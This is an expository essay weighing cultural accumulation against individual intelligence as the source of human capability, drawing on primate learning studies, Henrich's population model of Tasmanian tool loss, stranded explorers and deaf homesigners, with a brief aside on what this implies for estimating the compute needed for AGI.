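# Cultural accumulation versus individual brainpower as the source of human capability

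## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Human beings live in a wider range of places than any other land vertebrate, and they alone have built sciences and industries. They spread quickly. According to *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), people left Africa between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago. They reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, the latitude of Moscow by 40,000, the Arctic Ocean by 30,000, and almost the southern tip of South America by 13,000. By 5,000 years ago they occupied virtually every habitat on land outside Antarctica and some islands of Oceania. Modern science and industry developed only in the last few centuries.

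The main disputants agree that genetic adaptation to each new place explains little of people's ability to live in so many environments. In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) allows that changes in body shape and skin colour may have helped the Inuit settle the far north, but he thinks they owed much more to parkas, kayaks, igloos and harpoons. Boyd and colleagues interpret the evidence the same way. The two sides disagree about where the know-how came from. People may be individually cleverer than other animals, and so can work out a way of living almost anywhere. Or they may inherit and extend a stock of knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone.

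### The two accounts

An organism's niche is the role it occupies in an ecosystem. Tooby and DeVore (1987), in *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution*, introduced the term "cognitive niche" for the role of an animal that lives by reasoning about cause and effect. Their argument starts from the evolutionary arms race between animals and the organisms they eat. Nearly everything an animal eats is part of some other organism, which has evolved defences such as speed, burrows, shells or poisons. Those defences depend on genes, so they stay fixed within a lifetime. A human forager can build a mental model of the situation, find the weak point and mount a "surprise" attack that the organism has not evolved to resist, perhaps by setting a trap or removing the poison from a root. Pinker adds two more traits, cooperation among people who are not kin and grammatical language. A speaker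 can share a discovery in a few seconds without losing it, so each discovery brings more benefit, and the ability to make discoveries becomes more valuable. The cognitive niche account holds that humans succeed mainly through causal reasoning, with help from language and cooperation.

Boyd and colleagues answer with the cultural niche account. They accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but they deny that anyone is smart enough to learn alone everything needed to survive in even a single habitat. In their view, each generation starts with the tools and habits that the last one left, makes small changes, and copies whoever seems to do best. This copying can improve a technique that nobody understands. Suppose an archer notices that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own, so he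 copies its thickness, its taper and the plaiting that holds the sinew on. Only the plaiting made the difference, but the archer gets a better bow without needing to know why. Over many generations, as people also combine features from several good bows, this process produces equipment that works for reasons its users don't understand.

Each side's account includes what the other stresses. Tooby and DeVore treat culture as one of the things that entry into the cognitive niche made possible. Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby, in a passage that Boyd and colleagues quote against them, describe a "ratchet-like accumulation of knowledge". Stout and Hecht (2017), in *Evolutionary neuroscience of cumulative culture*, sort the literature into "individual cognition" and "cultural evolution" accounts and find the same overlap. Both camps hold that social learning makes knowledge easier to acquire. They disagree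 about how far human social learning differs from that of other animals and how large its effects were. Pinker compares human intelligence to the elephant's trunk and the narwhal's tusk, as an extreme product of ordinary natural selection, and he thinks it superfluous to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining the human mind. Boyd and colleagues locate the sharp break between humans and apes in cultural learning. They point out that cleverness varies widely among other animals (chimpanzees solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys far outdo opossums), yet no other species has a range like the human one. That argument is weaker than it looks, because Pinker's account also requires grammatical language and cooperation among non-kin, which chimpanzees, monkeys and opossums all lack in anything like the human form.

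The dispute is about which factor contributes more to human capability. If better brains and inherited knowledge each make the other more useful, asking for the share of each is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. The question becomes tractable when we hold one factor fixed and ask what a human brain can do without inherited knowledge, or what an ape's brain can do with access to all of it. Boyd and colleagues themselves answer the second question by noting that chimpanzees, "despite earnest efforts", do not become human by growing up among humans. Genes therefore matter on either account. The accounts differ on whether genes mainly supplied better reasoning or a better capacity to learn from others.

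### Ways of learning to crack a nut

Some wild chimpanzees and some human foragers crack nuts with stone or wooden hammers. *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees* (Neadle, Bandini and Tennie, 2020) breaks the skill into four steps: placing the nut on an anvil, picking up a hammer, lifting it, and bringing it down on the nut.

Individual learning, also called asocial learning, happens when an animal discovers something through its own trial, observation or reasoning. Social learning is any learning that depends on observing others, on their teaching, or on things they have made or left behind. It need not involve watching anyone. A young chimpanzee that finds a hammer stone among broken shells and starts banging has had social help, even if the chimpanzee that used the stone left an hour ago.

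Learners that do watch others may learn different things from what they see. In a lecture for the Cultural Evolution Society, Whiten defines imitation as copying the form of an action and emulation as learning from an action's results in the environment. An imitator that watches a nut being cracked copies the grip, the lift and the angle of the blow. An emulator learns that the nut opens and has food inside, then finds its own way to open one, perhaps by hurling it at a rock. Emulation works well enough when the method is obvious from the result, but otherwise the emulator has to reinvent the method.

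The line between the two is less clear in practice, as Stout and Hecht argue from stone knapping, which is making tools by striking flakes off a core. No two bodies are identical, so nobody can copy another person's blow exactly, and a small error can ruin the core. A novice watches, tries, fails, practises and watches again. In the training studies that Stout and Hecht describe, learners who practised for an average of 167 hours over 22 months clearly understood the craft better, but their manual control improved little. The expert passes on a flexible skill, which the novice must partly rediscover. Copying fidelity, meaning the probability or accuracy with which a learner reproduces what the person being copied does or knows, is therefore a matter of degree.

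A teacher actively helps the learner, whereas in most social learning, as Thornton puts it in another lecture in that series, the knowledgeable individual goes about its business and the burden falls on the learner. The definition of teaching is contested. Boesch, Bombjaková and colleagues (2019), in *Learning curves and teaching when acquiring nut-cracking in humans and chimpanzees*, cite a definition on which a teacher acts in order to increase the knowledge of someone who is ignorant or mistaken. Nobody can observe that aim directly in an ape, so in their fieldwork among Mbendjele foragers in the Republic of Congo and the chimpanzees of the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire, they recorded a wider class of interactions, including making tools or nuts available to a learner and correcting the learner's mistakes. They report many instances in both species. Someone who insists on the stricter definition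 can accept those observations and still doubt that the chimpanzees were teaching.

"Culture" also has broader and narrower meanings. Neadle and colleagues use a minimal definition for work across species, under which a behaviour is cultural if social learning influences it at all, even if only in how often it occurs. Chimpanzee nut-cracking very probably qualifies. Nuts and suitable hammers occur across the chimpanzees' African range, as *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* notes, but only some communities crack the nuts. The practice is also old. *Impacted Bones* (2026) dates stone assemblages in the home of the Taï chimpanzees to 4,300 years ago, or about 200 chimpanzee generations.

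Whether a lone chimpanzee could invent nut-cracking is a separate question, which Neadle and colleagues tested. They first gave captive chimpanzees nuts and tools with no hint of what to do, to test individual learning. They then supplied more and more social information to test emulation and finally imitation, with a human performing the full sequence. None of the 13 animals cracked a nut with a tool at any stage. However, nearly all were well past the ages, roughly 3.5 to 10 years, at which some researchers think wild chimpanzees are open to learning the skill, so the result does not settle whether chimpanzees can invent nut-cracking or must copy it. Nut-cracking may still be cultural in the minimal sense and yet something a single animal could invent. The cultural niche account relies on the stronger idea of cumulative culture, in which knowledge has grown over generations beyond what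 one individual could invent.

### Inventing, absorbing and final competence

In everyday use, "intelligence" can mean three things that need to be kept separate here. The first is the ability to invent, or to find a solution that nobody has shown you. The second is the ability to learn what others already know. The third is the competence that an educated adult has after years of doing both in a society with a great deal to pass on.

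Chimpanzees can absorb a skill from others that they fail to invent themselves. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers left a multi-step puzzle in the enclosures of two groups for three months. Many animals tried it and none solved it. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group to demonstrate the solution, and within two months 14 of the 66 others had learned it, each after seeing at least nine successes. The other 52 neither invented nor absorbed the skill, a reminder that absorbing is also an ability and that a good demonstrator does not guarantee learning.

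Pinker makes a similar distinction in people between inventing scientific knowledge and learning it. He writes that people left to themselves tend to have a medieval physics and a creationist biology, and that in most times and places their exact number words stop at "two". Yet some humans invented the pieces of modern knowledge, and all can learn them. Solving a mechanics problem that Aristotle could not have solved does not show that a physics student is more inventive than he was.

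An observer can usually see that people are competent, but not where their competence comes from. Pinker cites the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's description of Yanomamö men hunting an armadillo. They smoke the burrow with material from old termite nests, seal the other exits and listen at the ground for movement. When digging fails, one man knots a vine, pushes it down the hole and twirls it so that the others can hear where to dig. Pinker credits folk reasoning, "some passed down from earlier generations, some improvised on the spot". He is surely right that both were present, but the two accounts disagree about the proportion, and an observer could not determine it by watching the hunt.

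Two species can also reach the same competence by very different routes. Boesch and colleagues found that Taï chimpanzees reached their adult rate of cracking the hard *Panda* nut at about 10 years of age and Mbendjele people at about 40, while the adult rates of the two species did not differ significantly. This does not establish that chimpanzees are better learners, because the human technique is more complex and uses a metal bush knife as the anvil, so it depends on a tradition of metalworking that no chimpanzee has. Similarly, when an educated adult human outperforms an ape, the comparison measures competence, which includes what the adult has learned from their culture. The cognitive niche account requires humans to be far better than apes at inventing, while the cultural niche account requires them to be far better at learning from others and to have plenty to learn.

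### Terms from machine learning

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Language models, the systems that have come closest to it, are programs that take in text and predict how it continues. A language model's behaviour depends on adjustable values called parameters, often many billions of them. Training means adjusting these values to improve the model's output. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of mostly human-made text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce errors. Developers then train the model further, for example to follow instructions or to solve problems by trial and error.

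Training compute is the total arithmetic that all this takes. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. (FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a machine's speed.) Pretraining a standard language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of training text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

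Evolution is the only process that has produced human-level intelligence, so some forecasters use the computation it might have taken to estimate how much AGI will need. If human capability comes mostly from culture, evolution may be a poor guide, because much of the knowledge behind that capability accumulated outside people's genes. Whether AGI then looks easier or harder to build depends on whether an AI system can acquire that knowledge or has to produce its own.

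## Cumulative culture and how it builds up or decays

The cultural niche account depends on inventions building on one another over generations. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. Somebody makes an improvement, others adopt it, and it stays in use until somebody improves on it again. Simple models show when improvements accumulate and when they are lost, but researchers differ in what they mean by "cumulative".

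### What makes culture cumulative

Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reviewed the definitions in use and found a common core of four conditions. Someone changes a behaviour or invents a new one, others learn it socially, the change improves performance, and the sequence repeats so that one improvement follows another. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but the tradition fails the fourth condition because it has gone no further. Fashions in first names fail the third because they keep changing without the names getting any better.

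Boyd and Richerson had earlier emphasised the result. In a 1996 passage that Mesoudi and Thornton quote, they describe behaviours that "no single human individual could invent on their own". Cumulative culture in the strong sense requires both repeated improvement and a result of this kind.

That standard is hard to apply because nobody can raise a person in isolation to see what they invent. Mesoudi and Thornton point out that people in experiments bring a great deal of culture with them, and that the sessions last a few hours rather than a lifetime. They suggest measuring how likely a naive individual is to discover a behaviour, or how long the discovery takes, and treating the answer as a matter of degree. Other definitions are based on growing complexity. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) cites one on which a population's innovations must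 generate "more complex repertoires". But an improvement can also make something simpler, as when people straighten a path across a field.

Human technology has no obvious end point, whereas a path cannot be improved in this way once it is straight. Mesoudi and Thornton list five further features that help explain the difference. Some skills depend on earlier ones, as calculus depends on arithmetic. A tradition may split into several, and people may recombine the branches. They may also put an old device to a new use, as shipbuilders did when they hung rudders on iron hinges originally made for cathedral and castle doors. An invention can also create the need for others, as the car did for rubber tyres. Mesoudi and Thornton suspect that these features, rather than the four core conditions, explain human success. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*,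 makes a similar distinction between getting more out of a fixed set of natural phenomena and bringing new phenomena into use. Shaping a better bow stave is an example of the first, and putting poison on the arrow is an example of the second. Derex attributes the diversity and complexity of human culture to bringing new phenomena into use.

### Routes that improve without anyone inventing anything

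Whether homing pigeons have cumulative culture depends on the definition. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, a pigeon learned a route home over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with a naive partner. The experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird with another naive one, and continued this way for five generations. By the end, these chains flew shorter routes than lone birds or fixed pairs that had flown the course repeatedly. Mesoudi and Thornton say the result meets all four core conditions for cumulative culture.

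Dalmaijer (2024), in *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, reproduced the effect with simulated agents that follow four rules. Each agent follows a rough compass bearing to the goal, stays close to its companion and matches its heading, steers by landmarks stored on its first journey, and avoids sharp turns. The agents cannot communicate or judge how good a route is. Route efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the distance travelled, so a straight route scores 1. At the settings that gave the most improvement, efficiency rose by 0.091 per generation when a naive agent replaced an experienced one every 12 journeys. It hardly changed over the same number of journeys for lone agents and fixed pairs.

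The gain comes from the newcomers. An experienced agent tends to repeat the route it remembers, including any detours. A newcomer has no remembered route, so when it strays from its partner's path, it is more likely to stray towards the goal than away from it. Because the two stay together, the newcomer pulls its partner onto a slightly straighter route and then remembers that route. When Dalmaijer replaced either social proximity or route memory with random noise, the gain per generation fell below 0.001.

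Dalmaijer claimed in a 2022 preprint, *Cumulative culture spontaneously emerges in social navigators with imprecise memory*, that the agents met all four core conditions. In the later journal version, Dalmaijer says that they arguably do not, because greater efficiency is unlike a new behaviour and following a companion is not social learning as researchers traditionally define it. Following surely is social learning on a broad definition, since the follower acquires a route from another agent.

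Judged by the stronger criteria, inheritance added little to what one agent could find. Lone agents at their own best settings reached an efficiency of 0.863, against 0.884 for the best chains with turnover. Replacing memory with noise at the settings that produced those chains raised the final score slightly, to 0.894, which suggests that later generations were partly undoing detours that memory had preserved. Improvement also has to stop once the route is a straight line. Repeated improvement across generations therefore requires very little intelligence, and demonstrating it does not explain how people came to build kayaks.

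### Why small differences in copying matter

A kayak combines many techniques, each of which has to survive long enough for someone to add to it. Small improvements in how reliably people pass on a skill can make it last much longer. Suppose a skill passes down a single line, from one master to one apprentice, and each handover succeeds with probability *p*. On average, the line first fails at handover number 1/(1 − *p*). That is the tenth handover when *p* is 90%, the twentieth at 95%, and the hundredth at 99%.

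The effect is larger when a master has several apprentices. If five learners copy the same master and only one needs to succeed for the skill to survive, all five fail about once in 32 generations when *p* is 0.5 and about once in 98 when *p* is 0.6. With one learner per generation, the same increase in *p* would make the skill last only 2.5 handovers on average instead of 2.

Population models show the same pattern. In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) confirmed an earlier result that a trait's lifetime grows exponentially with fidelity, and noted that it grows faster in larger populations. They then used a simulation to test how longer lifetimes affect accumulation. The simulation tracks the traits in a group, not the individuals who carry them. A group starts with two of ten possible simple traits and goes through 5,000 events.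 Each event adds a simple trait from scratch, combines two existing traits, modifies one, or removes one, with less useful traits more likely to disappear. Lewis and Laland varied the frequency of each kind of event and scored the resulting cultures on the number, complexity and usefulness of their traits.

The loss rate had the most influence on the overall score. In separate regressions, it accounted for 75% of the variation, compared with 30% for the combination rate and about 10% for the modification rate. The rate of invention from scratch had no detectable effect. Cumulative culture appeared only when losses made up 50% of all events or fewer, and scores jumped when that share fell from 50% to 40%.

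The threshold of one half is the point at which a group in the simulation loses traits as fast as it gains them. It does not mean that people must copy with at least 50% accuracy, because the simulation contains no copying, only a loss rate that stands in for it. In the main runs, the four probabilities add up to one, so a lower loss rate also means more creation. To separate these effects, Lewis and Laland varied the rates independently. Loss still mattered most, although modification then mattered more than combination.

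Lewis and Laland's finding about invention from scratch deserves less weight. Their simulation does not allow anyone to invent a complex, highly useful trait in one go, so it excludes the lone genius by assumption. They defend this choice by saying that there is little evidence of such inventions in the history of technology. They also acknowledge that no data existed on the fidelity of different kinds of social learning, or on typical fidelity in different species. A modest advantage in copying could have had very large effects on our ancestors, but the simulation does not show whether they had one. Retention is also not always good, since groups that modified a lot and lost little ended up with many variants and no agreement on the best.

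### Henrich's model of population size

How well someone copies a craft is usually a matter of degree. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, treats skill as a quantity, *z*, such as how well someone makes fishhooks. In each generation, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation, whose level is *z*ₕ. Copying is difficult, so a typical learner falls short by an amount α. Learners also vary through luck, error and experiment, with a spread measured by β, so one of them occasionally surpasses the master.

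Henrich draws each learner's skill from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail that suits a process in which people repeatedly pick the best. The distribution peaks at *z*ₕ − α and its average is 0.577β higher, so the new generation's average skill is *z*ₕ − α + 0.577β.

The master's level depends on how many people there were to choose from. The best of *N* draws from a Gumbel distribution lies, on average, β ln *N* above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. If *z̄* is the old generation's average, then *z*ₕ = *z̄* + β ln *N*. Putting this into the expression for the new average and subtracting *z̄* gives the change per generation:

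Δ*z̄* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill improves when the right-hand side is positive, which requires *N* to exceed a critical size:

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Learners lose some skill when they copy, and copying the group's best performer has to make up for that loss. A larger group has a more skilled best performer. Variation among learners helps because the next generation copies only the luckiest result. Henrich also considers learners who sometimes copy their own parents, which slows all change but doesn't alter the critical group size.

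Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9* compares a simple skill (α = 7, β = 1) with a complex one (α = 9, β = 1). The formula gives critical population sizes of about 616 and 4,550 learners. In a population of 5,000, both skills improve, the simple one by 2.1 units a generation and the complex one by 0.1. If the population falls to 1,000, the simple skill still improves by 0.5 units a generation, but the complex skill declines by 1.5. The complex skill declines because a smaller population is less likely to include an exceptional fishhook-maker, not because anyone has become less intelligent.

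In this form of the model, skill rises or falls indefinitely. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2011) adds the assumption that knowledge becomes harder to acquire as it becomes more complex. One way to represent this is to let α grow in proportion to average skill. Growth then stops at a level proportional to 0.577 + ln *N*, so a tenfold increase in population, from 1,000 to 10,000, raises that level by only about 31%. Population size still matters, but much less than the critical threshold suggests.

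### Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and left them some 200 kilometres from the mainland. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes.

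Some of this difference reflects loss, although the Tasmanians may never have had some of the missing tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers from 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago the ratio was 15 to one, and bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Meanwhile, the stone tools became somewhat finer, which fits a model in which complex skills decay and simple ones improve.

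Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He leaves out children, assumes that men and women learned different crafts, and gets about 1,000 learners for a given skill, or 800 without older people. The formula then implies decline for any skill whose ratio of α to β exceeds about 7.5 with 1,000 learners, or 7.3 with 800. He assumes that Tasmanians were as able as anyone else. If he is right about the cause, Tasmania comes close to an experiment in which human brains stay the same and only the supply of inherited knowledge changes.

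Other archaeologists have argued that the Tasmanians made sensible choices. Grease and ochre may have protected them from the cold better than clothing did, and fishing may not have been worth the effort where seals were plentiful. Henrich replies by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and has similar resources. The Fuegians also hunted seals, but they had bows, fishing lines, seal nets, bird snares and sewn bark canoes. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they kept in touch with groups to the north. Among 23 foraging peoples, the Tasmanians tied with the Tiwi for the simplest food-getting technology. The Tiwi were about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland.

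The comparison makes it hard to attribute everything to climate. It also shows that population size alone is not a sufficient explanation, since the Tiwi outnumbered the Tasmanians, and Arctic foragers had the most complex equipment on average. This suggests that the environment matters too. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites by 3,800 years ago. Henrich takes this as evidence that people gave up fishing, but Bassett has proposed that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals.

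Henrich also considers whether tools were lost by chance. In a small population, a useful tool might disappear because the few people who made it had no pupils. He answers that random loss should not affect complex tools more than simple ones, and that people could have reinvented a lost tool over the following millennia. Under his own model, they may well have reinvented it many times, but the skill decayed again before it left any trace in the ground. This answer is coherent, but it makes the model harder to test, because archaeologists would find the same thing if nobody had reinvented anything.

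The model's main weakness is that Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any real tool, and the critical population size depends exponentially on their ratio. A ratio of 9 gives 4,550 learners, but a ratio 10% lower gives about 1,850 and one 10% higher gives about 11,200. The model can therefore be fitted to the loss of almost any tool at almost any population size. The decline in the worked example also looks too fast. Skill falls by 1.5β per generation, which is more than one standard deviation of skill among learners and would ruin a craft within a few lifetimes. Yet Tasmanians kept making bone tools for at least 6,500 years after the seas rose. Either their population was only just below the critical size, or the task became easier as the tools became cruder, which would slow the decline.

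Some archaeologists therefore place little confidence in population size as an explanation of changes in cultural complexity, in Tasmania or elsewhere. Defenders of the explanation accuse them of ignoring evidence that links population size to rates of innovation and linguistic complexity. The Tasmanian record is compatible with Henrich's model but cannot confirm it. The model does show that equally intelligent people could lose useful skills through isolation alone.

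Laboratory experiments in which chains of participants make and pass on paper aeroplanes, baskets and hand-axes give the general idea some support. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024), these studies find that cumulative culture is more likely when participants can teach or talk, and when groups are larger or only partially connected. The benefit of partial connection does not follow from Henrich's formula, in which more people to learn from is always better. An experiment by Derex and Boyd suggests a reason for it. Their task had separate lines of development, each leading to a different best design, which participants could combine to make new inventions. A group in which everyone sees everything may settle on one line early and have no others to combine it with. This would make occasional contact with neighbours especially valuable for a foraging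 people, and Tasmania had no neighbours after the flood.

### When copying does not help

In Henrich's model, improvements are lucky accidents of copying and take no extra effort. If invention takes time or involves risk, an individual does better to let others do it. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that this can cancel the benefit of social learning for the population as a whole, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

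Suppose that the right behaviour is worth 10 units and that working it out alone uses up 4, so an inventor always nets 6. A copier uses up nothing and imitates a random member of the previous generation. In one generation out of ten, the environment changes and earlier knowledge becomes worthless. When copiers are rare, they nearly always copy an inventor, so they are right 90% of the time and earn 9 on average. Copying therefore spreads, and copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be out of date. By the time copiers make up five-sixths of the population, they are right only 60% of the time and earn 6 on average, the same as inventors. The mixture is then stable, and people do no better on average than if nobody had copied.

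The result looks implausible given the human record, and it depends on two assumptions. One is that each individual either invents or copies, never both. Suppose instead that everyone copies first, checks whether the behaviour works, and invents only when it doesn't. If checking takes no effort, the whole population has the right behaviour every generation and needs to invent only one time in ten, which raises the average payoff to 9.6. This solution requires individuals who can recognise a failure and correct it, so the benefit of culture depends partly on individual reasoning.

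The other assumption is that an inventor gains nothing from what others already know. Under cumulative culture, someone who sets out to improve a bow starts from a good bow. The same 4 units of effort then produce a better result than any lone inventor could achieve, so copying raises inventors' payoffs as well as everyone else's.

Even then, people may prefer to wait for someone else to do the work. Mesoudi and Thornton describe cumulative culture as a cooperative dilemma of this kind, in which innovators put in the effort and others copy them with less. They suggest that open-ended accumulation may not have begun until institutions such as patents or patronage rewarded inventors. They also raise the possibility that groups whose members shared knowledge freely outcompeted groups of free-riders. Pleistocene foragers had no patents, so if inventors needed a reward then, it must have come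 from something else, such as prestige, or the company and help of people who wanted to learn.

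## What people can do without inherited culture

Henrich's model keeps people equally able and varies only how many others they can learn from. A thought experiment in Tomasello's 1999 book *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* removes the others altogether. He imagined a child growing up on a desert island with no human contact, and thought the child would behave very much like an ape, according to Duke Magazine's *What makes us human*. Tomasello and Moll (2010) explain in *The Gap is Social* that the child would still have the human adaptation for absorbing culture, but there would be "nothing there to absorb". They expect the same of a child raised by chimpanzees.

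Boyd and colleagues allow that people reason better than chimpanzees, so the child on the island could beat an ape at some problems and still starve for lack of knowledge. On Pinker's cognitive niche account, the child should devise traps and tools that no ape would think of. But that account also relies on language and cooperation, so even Pinker should expect the child to fall far short of an ordinary forager. The two accounts differ on how much the child could invent, but both imply that the child would be badly off.

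Nobody could run an experiment that deprives people of inherited culture, so researchers rely on cases where people lost part of it. In nearly all of these cases, the people lost something else as well.

### Explorers in unfamiliar country

Boyd and colleagues call one kind of case "the lost European explorer experiment". In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out with two ships to find the Northwest Passage. He had 129 men, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and when food ran short the men tried to escape on foot. All of them died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tins. The Netsilik Inuit, whose name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", had lived in the area for almost a thousand years.

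Franklin's men lacked local knowledge, but they had language, books, metal tools and experience working together as a crew. According to Boyd and colleagues, they were also as intelligent as the Inuit, but two years was not enough time for them to work out how to survive.

Explorers without local knowledge have struggled to survive in warm climates too. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 into the forests of Darien, in Panama, to look for a canal route. They were experienced frontiersmen, but they ignored the advice of the local Cuna people and soon ran out of food, although monkeys lived well in the same forest. When their fishhook broke they could not make another, and they also failed to make the spears, weirs and canoes that the Cuna used routinely. Several times they poisoned themselves with plants and animals. Most of them survived on palm nuts, which damaged their teeth,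 until a British survey team arrived with Cuna guides. Six men had died by then.

People who want to illustrate the value of local knowledge naturally choose expeditions that ended badly. Robert Burke's 1860 expedition into the Australian desert is another favourite, because neither advanced equipment nor long exposure to the desert helped him. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* calls such stories "compelling motivational narratives". That seems right, because they motivate a theory without testing it. Nobody has listed all the stranded parties and counted how many worked out how to survive on their own. A few failures can refute the claim that intelligence is always sufficient, but they cannot establish how often it is.

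Illness and poor leadership also weaken the inference. Some of the illness came from ignorance, since men who knew how to catch seals would have had fresh meat, which prevents scurvy. Lead poisoning would have been a separate handicap. Boyd and colleagues describe the region as unproductive even by Arctic standards and its Inuit groups as small, so even 129 skilled hunters might not have been able to feed themselves in one place.

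The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen began a two-winter stay on the same island in 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he went on to complete the Passage. A European could therefore acquire local knowledge quickly from people who had it. But Amundsen also had only a handful of men to feed, so knowledge was not the only difference between the two expeditions.

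Another objection is that Inuit hunters had both inherited techniques and practised them since childhood. Boyd is inconsistent about how much time a newcomer would need. He writes in *Culture* that two years was too short for Franklin's men to acquire the local knowledge, but later that stranded explorers had "ample learning time". If two years was too short, the deaths show that learning to live in the Arctic is slow, not that no individual could ever manage it. The men may also have had little reason to practise hunting seals while they still had tinned food.

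The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland had the practice at living in the Arctic that Franklin's men lacked. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew most, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found the Polar Inuit without kayaks, bows or the three-pronged fishing spears that other Inuit used. The Polar Inuit could not hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams. They remembered the missing tools, but nobody knew how to make them. In about 1862 migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools, and the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately. Their later kayaks resembled the broad Baffin type rather than the slim West Greenland type, which suggests they copied the newcomers.

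The Polar Inuit case is better evidence than Franklin's expedition. People who had lived in the Arctic all their lives, clearly needed the lost objects and remembered the finished versions went about 40 years without recreating them. But the Polar Inuit kept most of their culture, so their case covers only a few of the hardest things to make, in a small community that had just lost its experts.

### Children deprived of language and care

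The explorers had grown up in a culture before they lost access to the knowledge they needed. Children who grow up without language or ordinary company are closer to Tomasello's islander. Victor, a boy who came out of the woods of Aveyron in southern France around 1800, had apparently lived wild for years. Genie, an American girl, had spent most of her childhood shut in a room when the authorities found her in 1970 at the age of 13. Neither gained full command of a language.

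These children are unreliable examples of the human mind without culture. Nobody knows what Victor was like as an infant, and his family may have abandoned him because he was already disabled. Genie grew up with abuse as well as silence. Either history could damage a child's memory, attention and ability to learn, even if the lack of culture had no effect. Reports of wild children are also rare, and some may be exaggerated.

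Researchers could study many children from the Romanian state orphanages of the 1980s, but they faced the same difficulty. The orphanages fed children badly and had few adults to hold or talk to them. Malnutrition slows brain growth, so a low score on a later test might reflect hunger, neglect or lack of teaching. Many of the children partly caught up after adoption, but adoption improved their food, medical care, affection and schooling all at once, so researchers could not use it to separate the causes. The children had also not grown up without culture, since they still heard Romanian and wore clothes. These cases show that children need care to develop normally, which proponents of both accounts accept.

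### Deaf adults without a conventional language

Some deaf people grow up among relatives who care for them but do not sign. They cannot hear the spoken language around them, and if they never meet other signers, they communicate in gestures they invent themselves, called homesign. Adult homesigners are better evidence than neglected children because they have missed out on much less besides language.

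In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues tested four deaf adults in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29, who communicated with improvised gestures. All four had paid jobs and mixed with hearing friends and family. They did as well as hearing siblings and friends at mentally rotating objects. None had attended school regularly, so the researchers also tested four unschooled hearing adults who spoke Spanish. To check whether deafness or unclear instructions explained the results, they tested two deaf users of American Sign Language with the same improvised gestures.

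All four homesigners could recognise notes and coins and tell which was worth more, but their grasp of number was less exact when money wasn't involved. When they had to lay out as many objects as they had seen or felt, they were right 93% of the time for sets of one to three but 33% of the time for larger sets. The hearing group and the deaf signers scored 91% and 94% on the larger sets because they counted. The homesigners' answers centred on the right number but were often wrong. For example, one man retelling a story about ten sheep held up nine fingers.

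The homesigners did understand that a set has an exact size, though they had no reliable way to find the size of a large one. In another test, an experimenter put objects in a box, showed the number on her fingers, and then either changed the number of objects or left it the same. The homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time when the number stayed the same and never when it changed. After a change, they nearly always adjusted their answer in the right direction.

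Counting provides a way to do this, and the Spanish speakers had learned it without going to school. The homesigners lived among people who counted and had a practical use for counting, but in more than 20 years they had worked out only part of the procedure. They sometimes matched their fingers to objects they could see, but not to objects they felt one at a time, when it would have helped most. This is an unusually direct example of competent adults failing to reinvent something that seems simple to anyone who has learned it.

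Four people are a small sample, and lacking a language deprived them of much more than number words. Researchers had generally thought that tracking one to three objects did not depend on language, but *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* suggests that late exposure to a first language affects even that in deaf and hard-of-hearing children. If so, a missing list of number words cannot fully explain such difficulties.

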